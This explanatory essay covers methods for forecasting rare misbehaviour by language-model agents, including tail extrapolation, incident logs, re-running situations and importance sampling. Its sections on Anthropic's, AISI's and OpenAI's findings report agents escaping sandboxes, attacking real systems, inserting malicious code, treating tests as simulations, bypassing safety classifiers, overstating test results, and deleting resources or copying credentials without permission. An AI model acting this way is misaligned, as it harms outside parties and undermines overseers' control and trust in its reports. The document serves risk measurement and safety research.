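Most misconduct by language models, such as revealing a dangerous recipe, either happens or doesn't, with no natural measure of how close it came, like time to collision. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) instead measure the elicitation probability, the chance that a model shows a given behaviour each time it runs on the same input. An input that has never produced the behaviour may still have a 1% chance of producing it, which puts it much closer to failure than an input with a one-in-a-billion chance.

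Their forecast has four steps:

1. Estimate the elicitation probability *p* for each input in an evaluation set, drawn from the same population as the inputs the model will meet in use.
2. Convert each probability to a score, −ln(−ln *p*). A probability of 1% has a score of about −1.5, 50% has a score of 0.37, and 99% has a score of 4.6. The score has no upper limit, so high probabilities don't pile up.
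3. Take the ten highest scores and plot each against the logarithm of the share of inputs that score at least as high. Fit a straight line.
4. Extend the line to the much smaller shares that matter in a larger deployment.

A straight line here means the scores have an exponential tail, the *ξ* = 0 case of the generalised Pareto distribution. The method is named after the Gumbel distribution, which describes the maximum of many draws from such a tail. Fixing *ξ* at 0 avoids having to estimate it, which is difficult, but the forecast will be wrong if the true tail is not exponential. Jones and colleagues justify the choice partly by analogy with how regularly language models improve with longer training, so the assumption needs testing for each new kind of behaviour.

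If *S* is the share of inputs that score above *ψ*, the fitted line is:

ln *S* = *aψ* + *b*

Let *Q*(*n*) be the score that one input in *n* exceeds. At that score *S* is 1/*n*, so −ln *n* = *aQ*(*n*) + *b*, and therefore:

*Q*(*n*) = −(ln *n* + *b*)/*a*

Jones and colleagues print this last equation with −*b* instead of +*b*, which doesn't follow from their previous line. Schwarzer and Niekum (2026) use +*b* in *Training Agents to Fail Predictably*.

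Suppose one input in 100 scores above −2.0 and one in 1,000 scores above −1.5. The line through these two points has *a* = −4.6 and *b* = −13.8, and each tenfold increase in the number of inputs raises the score by 0.5:

| Number of inputs | Score that one of them exceeds | Elicitation probability |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | −2.0 | 0.06% |
| 1,000 | −1.5 | 1.1% |
| 10,000 | −1.0 | 6.6% |
| 100,000 | −0.5 | 19% |

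The worst input in an evaluation of 1,000 would probably fail no more than about 1% of the time, but among 100,000 inputs the developer should expect one that fails about 19% of the time. Using the wrong sign for *b* would change the 19% forecast to 99.6%.

Extending the line further magnifies the effect of small errors in the data. If the score at 1,000 inputs were −1.6 instead of −1.5, the forecast at 100,000 inputs would be 11%, and if it were −1.4, the forecast would be 29%.

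Jones and colleagues use the line to forecast three quantities:

- **Worst-query risk** is the highest elicitation probability among *n* inputs, which is 19% for 100,000 inputs in the example.
- **Behaviour frequency** is the share of inputs whose elicitation probability exceeds a chosen level. In the example, about one input in 5.4 million would fail more than half the time.
- **Aggregate risk** is the chance of at least one failure when each input runs once. It equals 1 − (1 − *p*₁)(1 − *p*₂)…(1 − *p*ₙ).

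Aggregate risk is closest to what a developer wants to know about its own agents. It can be high even if each input is very unlikely to cause an incident, because small probabilities add up over many runs.

### How accurate the forecasts were

In the first set of experiments, Jones and colleagues simulated people trying to get instructions for making 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. A version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet without the usual refusals wrote 100,000 queries for each substance. The researchers tested Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Claude 3 Haiku and the two corresponding base models, which had not yet been trained to act as assistants. From samples of 100 to 1,000 queries, they forecast the worst result among 10,000 to 90,000 other queries and compared the forecast with the actual value.

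In most of these experiments, the researchers calculated the probability that the model would produce one particular harmful sentence, or a key word in it. They didn't measure whether the model gave useful instructions, because running every query thousands of times would have cost too much.

The second set of experiments tested for misaligned actions. Claude 3.5 Sonnet answered two-choice questions about seeking power, avoiding shutdown, and copying itself or important information elsewhere. In one, it chose between resisting and accepting a temporary shutdown. These experiments varied the system prompt, the standing instructions that set up an assistant for a particular job, such as sales or medicine, and used 100,000 of them. They are closer to ordinary use because nobody was trying to provoke the model.

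The researchers compared their method with a log-normal baseline, which fits a normal distribution to all the scores and so extrapolates from typical inputs as well as extreme ones. The table gives the average error in powers of ten, so an error of 1 means that the forecast was wrong by a factor of 10:

| Behaviour and quantity | Gumbel-tail method | Log-normal baseline |
|---|---|---|
| Misuse, worst-query risk | 1.7 | 2.4 |
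| Misuse, behaviour frequency | 0.8 | 3.7 |
| Misuse, aggregate risk | 1.3 | 2.5 |
| Misaligned actions, worst-query risk | 0.06 | 0.12 |
| Misaligned actions, behaviour frequency | 1.0 | 4.1 |

The Gumbel-tail method did better in every row, but an error of 1.7 is still a factor of about 50. Forecasts improved with larger samples. With 900 queries, 86% of the misuse forecasts for 90,000 queries were within a factor of 10. The very small errors for misaligned actions probably come partly from the two-choice format, in which many probabilities were already high and had little room to rise. The error was about three times as large on questions where no sampled system prompt had pushed the probability of the misaligned answer above 50%.

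The direction of the error matters for safety because an underestimate gives false reassurance. In the misuse tests, the Gumbel-tail method underestimated the worst-query risk 34% of the time, compared with 72% for the baseline. For individual questions about misaligned actions, the figures were 24% and roughly 90%.

The method tends to overestimate partly because of how it plots the highest scores. Schwarzer and Niekum calculated the effect of this plotting for a perfectly straight tail and a deployment 100 times larger than the sample. On average, the forecast equals the worst score expected from a deployment 4.6 times larger than the one being forecast. This gives some margin of safety, but a developer can't rely on it when the tail isn't straight.

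Jones and colleagues also ran a smaller test in which they sampled 100 to 500 full replies to each query from Claude 3.5 Haiku and checked whether they contained the key word. The average error was 0.17 orders of magnitude, or a factor of about 1.5. When the worst query's chance of producing the key word was below 50% in the sample but above 50% in the larger set, the method predicted this three times out of four. These forecasts covered at most 10,000 queries, far fewer than a busy developer's agents handle.

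### When the sample misses a rare kind of input

Schwarzer and Niekum tested the method on prompts that people had sent to a chatbot and that the dataset's metadata marked as toxic. Their risk score was the probability that a model would begin its reply with an offensive word. For all eleven models, which had up to 32 billion parameters, the forecast was too low for at least some deployment sizes. At the deployment size with the largest error, the typical shortfall ranged from a factor of 5 to a factor of 246 across models. Larger models were not consistently easier or harder to forecast.

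This was a severe test, because each forecast used only 44 prompts and the factors come from each model's worst deployment size. But it shows that the cautious bias in the original experiments doesn't always hold on other data. A developer that treated the Gumbel-tail forecast as an upper bound could badly underestimate the risk.

Schwarzer and Niekum trace the error to three sources. The first is chance variation in the highest scores, which affects every forecast. The second is curvature, since the true scores rise above the line if the tail is heavier than exponential. The third is the absence of a rare and dangerous kind of input from the sample. In one of their experiments, a model had to keep a password secret, and about 0.3% of the prompts were attacks optimised to extract it. A sample of 44 prompts usually contained none of these attacks, while the deployment set of 891 usually contained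 at least one. The line fit the ordinary prompts well but did not fit the worst ones.

The same could easily happen with agents. Suppose one run in 100,000 gives an agent both an impossible task and an internet connection left open by accident. A sample of 1,000 runs will almost certainly not include this combination. The ten highest scores in the sample might all come from agents that skipped tests, and we couldn't use a line fitted to those scores to predict how an agent behaves when it can reach outside systems. A better curve-fitting method won't help if the common situations contain no information about the rare one.

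Schwarzer and Niekum propose changing the model instead of the forecast. They trained models so that the forecast from a small sample would match the worst scores in a larger set. In the password experiment, this reduced the squared error on new passwords by a factor of about 60. On the toxic prompts, their first attempts made the models' replies unusable, but a gentler version reduced the squared error by a factor of 3.2. They also warn that a model trained against a risk score may lower the score without becoming safer, for example by revealing the password later in its reply. They checked more than 8,000 longer replies from trained models for this and found no leaks.

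Small changes in wording are another source of error. In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) estimated the probability of harmful replies directly, using importance sampling, which samples rare replies more often and then corrects for the oversampling. They found that harmless-looking rewordings could change the probability by several orders of magnitude. For one question about spreading xenophobia, rewording raised the probability that Microsoft's Phi-4 model would give a harmful reply from about one in a million to 19%. An agent's transcript records only one version of its instructions, so the elicitation probability of that version may poorly predict what happens when another employee words the same request differently.

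### Severity in a log is usually a ranking

Peaks over threshold requires knowing how far apart events are in severity, but most severity scales give only their order. Suppose a developer's log contains 10,000 incidents at level 1, 1,000 at level 2 and 100 at level 3. Continuing the pattern gives 10 incidents at level 4 if level 4 is as far from level 3 as level 3 is from level 2. If it is twice as far, the same pattern gives one. The log doesn't show which distance is right, because the people who wrote the scale chose the distances between levels.

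Time to collision avoids this problem because it has a unit and is zero at a crash by definition. *Towards more efficient quantitative safety validation of residual risk* (2025) describes how researchers have used similar measures from ordinary driving to predict collisions. It also describes proposals to estimate how often an emergency-braking system would brake for no reason.

A developer can measure the severity of some agent failures as a number. *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models* (Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues, 2026) studies models that waste computing power by producing extremely long or repetitive replies, and measures severity by reply length or the amount of repetition. A developer could also use the number of records an agent deletes, the money it spends or the number of outside systems it contacts. However, Eshra and colleagues generated their prompts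 artificially, and they caution that their probabilities don't estimate how often the behaviour occurs in real use.

Permissions limit the damage agents can do, which complicates extrapolation. If most agents can reach at most 50,000 records, the tail of deletions will end near 50,000, and the fitted *ξ* is likely to be negative. A loss of a million records would then appear impossible. But it would become possible once the company gave its agents access to a larger database, even if the agents behaved as before.

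Elicitation probability avoids the problem of ranking because it is a true measurement, but it is hard to obtain for agents. Jones and colleagues could calculate the probability of a fixed sentence or a multiple-choice answer in one step. An agent's break-in may take hundreds of actions, with no single sentence that marks it. The developer would have to restart the same situation many times, or find one decisive command whose probability it could measure.

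### The dispute over near misses

Even a perfect measure of severity doesn't help if mild and severe events have different causes. Workplace safety experts have argued about this since the 1930s, when Herbert Heinrich proposed the accident triangle. ISHN's *The safety triangle* gives his ratio as 300 near misses to 29 less severe injuries to one major injury. If the ratio applied to agents, a developer that counted 3,000 near misses could expect about 10 severe incidents.

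Yorio and Moore, in *Examining Factors that Influence the Existence of Heinrich's Safety Triangle*, separate the theory's claim that mild and severe events occur in a ratio of this kind from its claim that they have similar causes. The second claim matters more to a company deciding what to fix, because if the causes are the same, preventing near misses will prevent deaths too.

Manuele (2017) calls it a myth that reducing the frequency of accidents reduces severe injuries to the same degree. Safety+Health's *Examining the foundation* quotes Taubitz, a former safety director at General Motors, who found that the hazards that killed workers were unrelated to those that caused sprains and strains. He said that belief in the triangle made it hard to convince senior managers of this. Marriott argues in *Triangular fallacy* that the theory does harm because companies focus on minor accidents and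 neglect the most dangerous work.

Some evidence supports the critics. ISHN's *EHS worldwide horizons* reports that 17 companies shared details of 72 deaths and near-fatal accidents, of which 33 involved contractors, who probably made up far less than half of the workforce. This small sample suggests that the worst accidents were concentrated in different work from the average injury. Heinrich's own data were also weak. Safety+Health reports the objection that he did not look for underlying causes and relied on accident reports by supervisors, some of whom had an interest in blaming the worker.

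Data from American mines support a weaker version of Heinrich's triangle. Less severe incidents at a mine can help predict deaths there in a later year, although with significant caveats. This may be because a badly run mine has more accidents of every kind. Its minor injuries would then be a useful warning even if they had different immediate causes from the deaths, but preventing them wouldn't necessarily prevent the deaths.

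For AI agents, both sides could be partly right. A model that often ignores small restrictions may also be more likely to ignore large ones, so a rise in minor violations is a reason to investigate. But suppose agents produce 300 mild incidents a month, and in 270 of them the agent overstates how well it tested its code. If the developer retrains the model and eliminates those 270, a fixed ratio of severe to mild incidents implies that the expected number of severe incidents also falls by 90%. If the severe incidents came from agents finding open routes to the internet, the expected number might not fall at all.

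Near misses are most likely to help if they could have become the severe incident in question. For break-ins, these include runs in which a model used a misconfigured sandbox without reaching an outside system, as Anthropic found in its own evaluations. The developer can assess how far each agent got and how many more steps it would have needed to break in. Overstated test results belong in a separate tail. Splitting the log by cause leaves fewer events in each group and makes the forecasts less precise, but pooling the events would produce a precise forecast of a mixture that may be unrelated to break-ins.

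### When future runs differ from the sample

Jones and colleagues assumed that evaluation and deployment inputs came from the same distribution. Internal logs fit this assumption better than most test sets, because this month's work often resembles last month's. But employees give agents harder tasks as they learn to trust them, and a new model may behave differently on the same tasks.

Populations that differ only slightly overall can differ greatly in the tail. When Schwarzer and Niekum drew the sample in the password experiment only from the mildest type of prompt and tested the forecast on the others, the squared error rose from 3.1 to 13.8. They also proved that two distributions can be almost identical by standard measures and still have extremes that are arbitrarily far apart. A developer could therefore confirm that the average task had barely changed since last month and still get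 a forecast that was far too low.

Jones and colleagues suggest updating the forecast continuously during deployment. The highest elicitation probability so far would serve as a warning of how close a model is to some behaviour, and the line would estimate how many more runs the developer could allow at low risk. This makes gradual change easier to notice. It offers less protection when the developer gives its agents a new tool, because there would be no scores yet from runs with that tool.

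### Testing a forecast on the log itself

A developer can check an extrapolation before relying on it by fitting the tail to a small part of the log, forecasting the most extreme events in the rest, and comparing the forecast with what happened. For example, the developer could use 100,000 runs to predict the largest unauthorised deletion in 10 million others, then repeat this with different samples. If the forecasts are usually too low by a factor of 20, the developer knows not to trust further forecasts made the same way.

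How the developer divides the log affects how hard the test is. Angell and colleagues used 30% of 7,725 queries to predict the worst risk among the other 70%, and the predictions were good. But the queries were 309 questions in 25 wordings each, so a random division would put versions of nearly every question in both sets. The predictions also extended only to a set little more than twice as large. Randomly dividing an internal log would have a similar weakness, because runs from the same employee or scheduled job would appear in both parts.

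Splitting the log by date is a harder and more realistic test. The developer fits the tail to January's runs and predicts February's worst event, so the result depends on changes in tasks and permissions as well as the shape of the tail. The developer can also hold out whole teams or projects to test whether the forecast works for people whose runs were not used to fit it.

Splitting the log can only test forecasts up to the number of runs it contains. If a method accurately predicts events in 10 million runs from a sample of 100,000, extending it to a billion runs still assumes that the same pattern continues for another factor of 100. A situation that arises once in 100 million runs would probably not appear in the log, so the method could pass every test and still miss the most important incident.

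## Re-running situations to measure small probabilities

A developer that knows of a dangerous situation can recreate it, run the agent in it many times, and count how often the agent misbehaves, without waiting for the situation to recur in the logs. This gives the agent's propensity to misbehave, which is the rate of misbehavior per occurrence of that situation. Multiplying the propensity by how often the situation arises, for which logs are the main evidence, gives the incident rate.

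Two developers could each have one incident per 10 million sessions for opposite reasons:

| | Developer A | Developer B |
|---|---|---|
| Situation | A software test keeps failing | The task is impossible and the sandbox has an open route to the internet |
| Share of sessions | 1 in 10 | 1 in 5 million |
| Propensity | 1 in a million | 1 in 2 |
| Incident rate | 1 in 10 million | 1 in 10 million |

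Developer A can't stop tests from failing, so it has to retrain the model or block the harmful command. It will also struggle to tell whether the retraining worked, because 10,000 runs would almost certainly contain no incident either before or after. Developer B can measure its agent's propensity with a few dozen runs, and it can remove the danger by closing the route.

The two rates would also rise by different amounts if the situations behind them became more common. If failing tests came up in every session, developer A's rate would rise only tenfold. If a configuration error gave developer B's agents the same impossible task and open route in one session in 1,000, its rate would rise to one incident in 2,000 sessions.

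### Restarting Anthropic's incidents

Anthropic re-ran its break-ins in two ways. It restarted models from points inside the original transcripts, and it built simulations that began from scratch.

The restarts show that one transcript is weak evidence of how a model tends to behave. The internal research model stopped its attack after it recognised a real company. When Anthropic restarted it from that point, with up to 10 more actions allowed, it backed off in only 5.5% of the restarts, so stopping the first time may have been luck. If each set of 10 actions carried an independent 5.5% chance of stopping, the model would stop within 100 actions about 43% of the time. If its decisions were strongly correlated, it could continue indefinitely. Anthropic doesn't know which is closer to the truth.

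Small changes to the situation sometimes changed the model's behavior substantially. Claude Opus 4.7 acted against the real company's website in about 69% of restarts. Adding a domain record showing that the business was years old left the rate at about 67%. A banner stating that access was not permitted lowered it to 23%, and a note from the operator prohibiting access lowered it to zero. With Mythos 5, a reminder of which systems were in scope stopped the model 90% of the time when it was the last thing in the transcript, but only 40% when it came three turns earlier. A developer that counts "agent reaches an outside system" as one situation would therefore average together situations with very different incident rates.

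Restarting a transcript is less informative about models other than the one that produced it. When Anthropic placed Claude Opus 5 at a decision point in Mythos 5's transcript, Opus 5 declined to proceed every time, but it almost never declined at a decision point in the research model's transcript. In both cases, Opus 5 was continuing from another model's actions, and Anthropic sampled only its next turn. Opus 5 might never have reached either point by itself.

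### Simulating the incidents from scratch

For the simulations, Anthropic used an automated auditor, an AI system that constructs the environment and tries to draw out misbehaviour. One scenario was a hacking exercise with no solution inside the permitted scope. Another set consisted of coding and data tasks that a model couldn't complete without probing or breaking its sandbox. The table gives the share of runs with a severely harmful action in the first scenario and with an attempted escape in the second:

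| Model | Hacking exercise | Sandbox tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 21% | 56% |
| Claude Mythos 5 | 82% | 59% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 31% | 15% |
| Claude Mythos 5.1 | 33% | 0% |

The hacking results come from 150 runs, enough to show that Mythos 5 behaved much worse than the newer models but too few to rank Opus 5 against Mythos 5.1. Opus 4.6 had the lowest rate of the four models in the hacking exercise but nearly the highest in the sandbox tasks, so neither column measures a general tendency to misbehave.

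A third simulation was based on parts of the attack on Hugging Face. None of the released models that Anthropic tested carried out the attack, but a version of Claude Opus 4.8 deliberately trained in environments that encourage cheating did so in 38% of runs. This result makes the released models' zero rates more informative, because it shows that the simulation can elicit the attack from at least one model.

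Anthropic advises caution about the absolute rates, which are probably higher than a fixed environment would produce because the auditor actively tries to elicit misbehaviour. The models were also right that they were in a simulation. The newer models took severely harmful actions only when they said the environment was simulated. In 76% of the runs in which Mythos 5 did severe harm, it treated the whole environment as simulated. In the other 24%, it accepted that the infrastructure was real but reasoned that the people it met were bots or actors.

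These rates would overstate the danger if Mythos 5 did harm only when it correctly recognised a simulation, but the restarts give some reason to doubt that. At one decision point, adding evidence that the system was real raised the share of restarts in which the model said the target might be real from about 11% to 88%, but it still acted outside its sandbox about 45% of the time. Only an unambiguous statement that the host was on the public internet stopped it from using its original route, and even then it looked for a simulated alternative in 22% of restarts.

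Anthropic also does not know how often ordinary use presents an impossible task or unclear permissions of this kind. If one session in 100,000 did, a propensity of 33% would imply 3.3 incidents per million sessions; if one in 10 million did, it would imply 0.033. Anthropic's internal monitoring of Mythos 5.1 caught only "rare cases" of the model working around safety classifiers or broken permission checks. Those acts are milder than the ones in the simulation, and the monitoring may have missed some, but the contrast with the simulation suggests that everyday work seldom creates such conditions.

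### AISI's 122 runs

The exercise in which agents acted against real people gives a propensity measured on the live internet. AISI ran it with seven models and found 19 unsanctioned actions in 10 of the 122 runs. It attributed 17 of the actions to Mythos 5 and the other two to a single run of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, which gives this breakdown:

| Model | Runs | Runs with unsanctioned actions | Share |
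|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5 | 43 | 9 | 21% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 35 | 1 | 3% |
| Five other models | 44 | 0 | 0% |
| All | 122 | 10 | 8% |

The overall figure of 8% therefore understates Mythos 5's propensity in this exercise and overstates that of the other models.

If the runs were independent, the 95% interval for Mythos 5 would be about 10% to 36%. They weren't, because one agent left public messages on GitHub with instructions for reusing the accounts and files it had created, and later agents found and used them. Most of the 19 actions also came from one sustained line of activity by a single agent. For both reasons, the true uncertainty is wider than this interval.

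The runs also differed in the situation they presented. In some, an error in the instructions led the agent to believe that no solution existed within the permitted scope. Impossible tasks may encourage misconduct, but they don't fully explain it here, since agents sometimes overstepped even when they had what they needed to solve the exercise as intended.

AISI concluded that it could not yet say how likely such behaviour is in other contexts. In October, it published a follow-up, *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident*, which examines why Mythos 5 tried to insert malicious code into an open-source project. iTnews' *Anthropic's Mythos 5 targeted real developers in UK cyber test* reported that AISI had scanned about 40,000 older evaluation transcripts for similar behaviour. If none of those transcripts contained it, the pooled rate would fall to about 1 in 4,000, but the chance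 of Mythos 5 behaving this way in this exercise would still be about 21%.

### When plain repetition takes too many runs

Plain repetition works well for propensities of 8% or 80%, but developer A would need about 100 million runs to measure a propensity of one in a million to within about 10%.

Rare-event simulation methods can achieve the same precision with far fewer runs. Importance sampling makes the rare event more common and corrects the estimate for that change, while splitting breaks the path to the event into more likely steps.

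### Importance sampling

In importance sampling, the developer runs an altered copy of the model that misbehaves more often. It then gives each incident a weight, the likelihood ratio, to undo the alteration:

estimated propensity = (1/*N*) × sum of *p*(*y*)/*q*(*y*) over the runs that contain an incident

Here *N* is the number of runs, *y* is everything the model wrote in one run, *p*(*y*) is the probability that the original model would write it, and *q*(*y*) is the probability that the altered copy would. The developer can calculate both probabilities because a language model assigns a probability to each token (a word or piece of a word) it writes.

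Suppose the original model deletes a database once in a million runs and the altered copy does so in 10% of runs. If every deletion has the same likelihood ratio, each has a weight of 0.000001/0.1, or 0.00001. In 1,000 runs of the copy, the developer would see about 100 deletions, and the estimate would be 100 × 0.00001/1,000, which is one in a million. The standard error would be about 10% of that estimate. Getting the same precision from the original model would take about 100 million runs.

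The trouble starts when the event can happen in several ways and the alteration favours one of them. Suppose the original model is equally likely to delete the database by running a script or by changing a configuration file, with a chance of 0.5 per million for each. The altered copy runs the script in 10% of runs but changes the file in only one run in 100,000. A deletion by script then has a weight of 0.000005, and a deletion by configuration change has a weight of 0.05, which is 10,000 times larger. The developer does 1,000 runs:

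| Deletions in 1,000 runs | How often this happens | Estimated propensity, per million |
|---|---|---|
| About 100 by script, none by configuration change | 99% of the time | 0.5 |
| About 100 by script, one by configuration change | 1% of the time | 50.5 |

The estimates average to the correct value, one per million, but almost all of them are half that and a few are about 50 times too high. A typical estimate also looks precise, because its weights are all equal and so its calculated standard error is only about 10%. Nothing in the data shows that a route is missing.

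Long outputs make extreme weights more likely, because a run's weight is the product of the ratios for all its tokens, and an agent's run can contain many thousands of tokens. If the original model gave each of 1,000 tokens a probability 1% higher than the altered copy did, the weight would be about 21,000.

### Splitting

Splitting uses the original model throughout. Suppose an agent has a 1 in 100 chance of finding an open route out of its sandbox, then a 1 in 100 chance of scanning outside systems, and then a 1 in 100 chance of breaking into one. The developer does 10,000 runs, and about 100 find the route. It saves the state of those runs and restarts from them 10,000 times, and about 100 of the restarts scan outside systems. It then restarts 10,000 times from the saved states of those runs, and about 100 break into a system. Multiplying the three proportions gives an estimate of one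 in a million from 30,000 partial runs.

If the saved states are about equally likely to lead further, the standard error is about 17% of the estimate. Matching that precision by plain repetition would take about 34 million runs. The error is much larger if a few saved states account for nearly all the later break-ins.

Splitting needs a measure of progress towards the incident. *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment* notes that Webb and colleagues used splitting to test image-recognition systems, where a safety score could supply the intermediate levels. There is often no such score for agents' misconduct. An agent can also skip the steps the developer chose as levels, for instance by breaking into an outside system without scanning it first, and the estimate would then omit that path.

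### How Iterative Unalignment works

In *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models* (2024), Gabriel Wu and Jacob Hilton used importance sampling to estimate how often random inputs would make a particular token the model's most likely next token. Iterative Unalignment, a later method, instead keeps the input fixed and estimates how often sampling from the model would produce a rare output.

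It finds the altered copy by training it. Besides a test for whether the event happened, the developer supplies a surrogate, a score that tends to rise as the event becomes more likely and that is informative even when the event doesn't happen. For the event "the model writes a particular word", the surrogate is the average logarithm of the probability that the copy gives to that word at each step. The procedure is:

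1. Start with a copy of the model and generate 128 outputs from it.
2. Calculate the surrogate for each output, and subtract a penalty for how far the copy's token probabilities have moved from the original's.
3. Adjust the copy's weights to increase the result.
4. Check how uneven the likelihood ratios are. If they are too uneven, strengthen the penalty, and if they are more even than necessary, relax it.
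5. Repeat 300 times, then freeze the copy, generate fresh outputs, and apply the importance-sampling formula.

The fourth step uses the effective sample size. For *n* incidents with weights *w*, its ratio to the actual number is:

(sum of *w*)² / (*n* × sum of *w*²)

In the database example, 100 deletions by script and one by configuration change would give a ratio of about 1%, so the 101 incidents would carry about as much information as a single one. Without the configuration change, the ratio would be 100%, because the check only detects uneven weights among the incidents that occur and can't detect a route that the copy never takes.

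The choice of surrogate affects which routes the copy explores. Suppose the event is that an agent gains extra permissions and then issues a destructive command. The developer could use the probability of the command alone as the surrogate. Some outputs would then contain the command without the agent having gained the permissions, which wastes runs but doesn't bias the estimate. A surrogate that covered only one of several destructive commands would be more harmful. The copy might almost never use the others, and most estimates would then be too low.

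### Test events, accuracy and cost

The researchers tested the method on 319 events with two small models, GPT-2 Small (about 120 million parameters) and Gemma-2 (about 2.6 billion). The prompts asked for or began a story, and the outputs were 10 to 50 tokens long. Of the events, 246 required the model to write one particular token, 10 required three tokens, either in a set order or in any order, and 63 required a simple classifier to rate the text as profane.

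The events were simple so that the researchers could check the answers. At each step, a model gives every token some probability, including the tokens it doesn't output. The researchers added up the chances that a particular token would appear for the first time at each step, then averaged these sums over about a million ordinary outputs. This let them measure probabilities near one in a billion to within roughly 1%.

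The standard was that 95% of repeated estimates had to be within a factor of 10 of the true value. For single tokens with probabilities between one in 100 million and one in 10 million in 50-token GPT-2 outputs, Iterative Unalignment typically needed about 1,100 outputs after training to meet this standard, while plain repetition needed about 92 million. Training took another 38,400 outputs for each event. The whole process took about 37 minutes on one graphics processor, compared with about 25 days for plain repetition.

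The method was less precise with only 128 outputs after training. For GPT-2's single-token events rarer than one in 10 million, 95% of estimates were typically within a factor of about 15.

The method saved less computing time for events with several tokens. Including training, it cut computing time by at most a factor of 35 when the three tokens had to appear in order, and by at most 11 when they could appear in any order, because the copy then had to cover more routes. For the most common any-order event, with a probability of about 0.7%, the method took roughly 146 times as much computing time as plain repetition, so it makes sense only when the event is rare enough to justify the training.

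The researchers also compared Iterative Unalignment with a method that repeatedly rewrites the ends of outputs and favours rewrites with a higher score. That method worked for events with probabilities around one in 1,600 and one in 90,000, but never produced any of the three rarer events in the comparison. Iterative Unalignment estimated the probability of the rarest event at 12.9 per billion, close to the true value of 14.4 per billion.

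These results are for events much simpler than an agent deleting a database. Writing "Sorceress" in a story takes one token in a short text, while Anthropic's break-ins involved hundreds or thousands of actions. Errors were already larger on Gemma-2 than on GPT-2, and they grew when the surrogate didn't match the event exactly. With real failures, the developer would have a less exact surrogate and no independent way to check the estimate.

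A developer could in principle extend the method to tool use. If a tool responds to the same command in the same way for both versions of the model, the probability of its response appears in both *p* and *q* and cancels out. But the developer would be running a model it had trained to misbehave, so it would need an accurate simulation of every tool that could do damage.

### From one input to a deployment rate

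Even a perfect estimate from Iterative Unalignment would apply to one fixed input. For an agent, that means one set of instructions, files, permissions and earlier messages. The rate in deployment is an average over all the inputs that agents receive:

incident rate = sum of (share of sessions with an input × propensity on that input)

A few inputs can dominate this sum. Suppose the agent's propensity is one in a billion on 99.99% of inputs and 1% on the other 0.01%. The overall rate is about one in a million, and nearly all of it comes from the small group. A developer that picked one input at random and precisely measured the agent's propensity on it would almost certainly get one in a billion, which is 1,000 times too low. Angell and colleagues found that harmless-looking changes in wording can move an input from one group to the other.

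Running 10,000 randomly chosen inputs once each gives a better estimate of the overall rate than running one input 10,000 times. Repeating the same input is useful when the developer wants to know which inputs are dangerous, or needs each input's probability of causing an incident for an extrapolation such as the one by Jones and colleagues. A developer who deliberately chooses suspicious inputs needs to know what share of all sessions they make up before combining the results.

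The measured probability also depends on where the re-runs start. Suppose a developer restarts an agent just after it has found a route to the internet, and it attacks in half of the restarts. If the agent finds the route in one in 1,000 runs of that task, the probability that it attacks, measured from the start of the task, is one in 2,000. Using 50% for every session that begins with the task would overstate the rate by a factor of 1,000. A new model may be better at finding the route, so the developer would have to measure that step again too.

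Re-running a situation can lower the upper bound on the incident rate that a developer gets from a log with no incidents. Suppose a developer checks a million independent sessions and finds that a certain situation never arose, which gives an upper bound of three per million on how often it arises. If the agent misbehaves in one in 1,000 re-runs of that situation, the bound on incidents from that source falls to three per billion. If it misbehaves in 82% of them, the bound is about 2.5 per million, hardly better than the three per million from counting incidents alone. The calculation covers only the situation that the developer thought to recreate.

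## Whether employees' use represents outside use

A developer that knows how often agents cause severe incidents when its employees use them may want to apply that rate to its customers' use. This works only if employees' and customers' runs are alike in the ways that affect incidents, or if the developer can correct for the differences.

Internal logs cover the right population for estimating risks from agents the developer runs itself, whoever is harmed, so these estimates don't need transport. Such risks include agents deleting the developer's research or misusing its credentials. They also include future break-ins like Anthropic's, which hit outside companies although no customer had started the runs. The developer does need transport to predict what agents will do on a customer's machine.

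In its system card for GPT-5.6, OpenAI also treats its results from employees' coding agents as a signal about internal risk "rather than as a direct measure of external deployment safety".

### The six premises

Applying an internal rate to customers without any correction requires six premises:

1. Customers use the same model, with the same settings.
2. The same safeguards are in place.
3. Customers set comparable tasks.
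4. Customers are comparable users, with similar skill and intentions.
5. Their agents have comparable access to data, credentials and other systems.
6. The developer would detect the same share of incidents in both populations.

Employees often use a model before it is finished. OpenAI's internal logs for GPT-5.6 Sol, for example, included runs of a pre-final version. Employees may also use different settings from customers. OpenAI's staff widely use the highest reasoning-effort settings, which let the model think for longer. OpenAI suspects that the model's persistence at these settings partly explains why it takes severe unwanted actions more often than GPT-5.5. Instructions that stress persistence can strengthen the effect. A customer who chooses a lower setting may therefore see fewer incidents from the same model.

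Long autonomous runs can also make the internal incident rate higher than the rate among customers. After trying its long-horizon model internally, OpenAI found that its models were worse at remembering instructions on long runs. If customers mostly give their agents short tasks, this problem will affect them less.

Anthropic's public models have classifiers that block prohibited cyber activity, such as writing malware. Its cybersecurity evaluators and some early partners use models with these safeguards reduced, so an incident rate estimated from their runs is probably too high for ordinary customers. The classifiers matter less for other incidents. They might stop an agent from publishing a malicious package, but probably not from deleting the wrong database.

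Safeguards can also be stronger inside the company. According to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the company's internal monitoring of the model alerts people who can stop a run. A customer who leaves an agent working overnight may have nobody ready to stop it.

Software engineers at an AI company mostly give agents coding and research tasks, and they know how agents tend to fail, so they may notice a dangerous command that an inexperienced customer would approve. Even two groups of programmers can have very different rates, as Transluce found when it compared its own sessions with those of open-source developers.

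Customers' agents may also encounter more hostile inputs, such as web pages or emails with hidden instructions that try to take control of the agent. In OpenAI's tests, GPT-6 Astra resisted 99.79% of these attacks, so 0.21% succeeded. At that rate, there would be about 0.2 successful attacks per million runs if agents encountered one attack in every 10,000 runs, and about 21 per million if they encountered one in every 100. Real attacks may be easier or harder to resist than OpenAI's. A company whose agents mostly read its own code would learn little about this risk from its logs.

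**Access.** An employee's agent may be able to reach shared computing clusters and colleagues' credentials. In one internal run that OpenAI describes, GPT-5.6 Sol couldn't find three virtual machines the user had told it to delete, so it chose three others and ran a destructive clean-up on them. In another, it searched hidden stores of credentials and copied some to another machine without permission. A customer's agent with access to only one folder couldn't have done either. But some customers give an agent full control of their live systems, so differences in access can make the internal rate too high or too low as an estimate of the outside rate.

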